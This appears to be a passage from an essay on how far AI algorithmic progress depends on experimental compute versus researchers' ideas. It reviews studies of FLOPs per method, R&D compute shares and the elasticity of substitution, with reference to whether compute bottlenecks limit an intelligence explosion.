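Researchers also use computers to find ideas and to tell the good ones from the bad, so credit can't be divided between hardware and ideas as neatly as all these explanations imply. Hinton would have gone on believing in the Boltzmann machine if he hadn't been able to simulate it. If faster machines help people find better methods, some of the credit for those methods is due to the hardware.

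In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure this contribution. He listed 36 methods used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the FLOPs used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The table shows some of his examples, with speeds in trillions of FLOPs per second.

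| Method | Year | Purpose | FLOPs | Hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2016 | Splits words into common pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Replaces recurrence with attention | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Rescales signals inside the network | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO | 2020 | Spreads a model's memory over many processors | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

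These are small amounts by current standards. Eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, running at full speed, could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in less than an hour and a half. Barnett found that about half of the 36 methods would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half if nobody could own more than eight H100s. A quarter of the methods needed hardly any FLOPs, though some, like ZeRO, needed many processors for a short test.

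However, the FLOPs used per method grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that used negligible compute. Computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical method nearly doubled every year. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOPs, 25,000 times as many as the transformer. This doesn't prove that new methods require so much compute, since researchers with large computers may run larger experiments than they need to.

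Barnett's figures also leave out unsuccessful experiments, which may use most of the compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on all computing for research and development with what they spent on the final training of released models:

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share for final training |
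|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 23% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training text, and models the companies never released. Nobody outside these companies knows how much went to each. But if a large part went to experiments, dividing progress into "compute" and "methods" by counting only the final training run is misleading, because it leaves out the compute used to find the methods.

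The computing time needed to find an idea is easier to see in an automated search, because the total includes the failures. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) reports on searches in which AI models propose and test new methods. A complete set of five searches took tens of processor-hours for predicting how long people would watch a video, hundreds for ranking, and thousands for pretraining language models. Although the searches tested most proposals on small amounts of data and saved full training for the most promising, the total still depended heavily on how much computing time each test took.

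Small-scale tests can also miss a good idea. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a transformer needs. Its benefits weren't obvious when it appeared in 2019, because researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem. He argues that the benefits of the largest advances have also been hard to see at small scale, with the transformer as his main case. Yet the experiments that introduced the transformer used little enough compute to fit under either of Barnett's limits. Its full value appeared only at a larger scale, but it was already good enough at translation for people to notice.

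### Can more thinking replace more compute?

If researchers can make up for a small computer by choosing their experiments better, hardware matters less for discovery. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other. When it is below 1, progress eventually hits a ceiling set by the scarcer input. A common formula for research effort is

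F = [½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ]^(1/p), with p = 1 − 1/σ

where K is compute for experiments and L is the work of researchers, both set to 1 at the start. The table shows what the formula gives if the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers | Ceiling with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 32 | None |
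| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ from how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. In their first model σ was 2.58, meaning that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher. That would make compute and researchers easy to substitute for each other.

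Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending towards compute anyway, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. This model gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

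The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training. An error in this ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over the years.

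The assumption is especially damaging to the second model. Once training compute is in the equation, research compute adds no information, so σ depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices. Whitfill also agreed with a critic that the difficulty of hiring quickly, which wages don't reflect, would bias the result. He and Wu co-wrote Cunningham's later paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

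Other researchers have used estimates from manufacturing, where one study put σ at 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that this is too low for AI research, because AI researchers can run small models to predict how large ones will work, and factories can't do that with washing machines. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's AI chips could support fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the chip supply. If such experiments were essential, progress in methods should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

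Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. These are small compared with a full training run but far larger than anything available a few years ago, and they may be large enough to show which methods work at scale. This seems a good answer to Davidson's point about the number of near-frontier experiments. It doesn't refute his main claim, though, because Josephson accepts that researchers can learn a lot from experiments well below the largest size. Estimates of progress in methods also vary so much that a moderate slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

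AI agents allow a more direct test, because experimenters can change how much they reason and how much compute they get. In *TasteVal* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5.0 model needed less compute for its experiments when it reasoned more. A version that reasoned beyond the model's highest setting was 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the total cost rose by 53%. The margin of error on the efficiency figure ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may not have improved efficiency.

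*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes the opposite change. OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on much faster processors, attempting each one three times. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. These scores are not very reliable, because automated reviewers score such papers too highly, but the result suggests that extra computing power does little to help a researcher who designs poor experiments.

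Cunningham and colleagues discuss an agent that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of reasoning and experiments. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 in labour per 1% gain in speed. The agent's figures come from a single run.

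Ho and Whitfill propose a better experiment, which would assign researchers compute budgets at random and compare their discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This survey would be much cheaper, but the answers would depend partly on whether the managers already believed that hardware or ideas mattered more.
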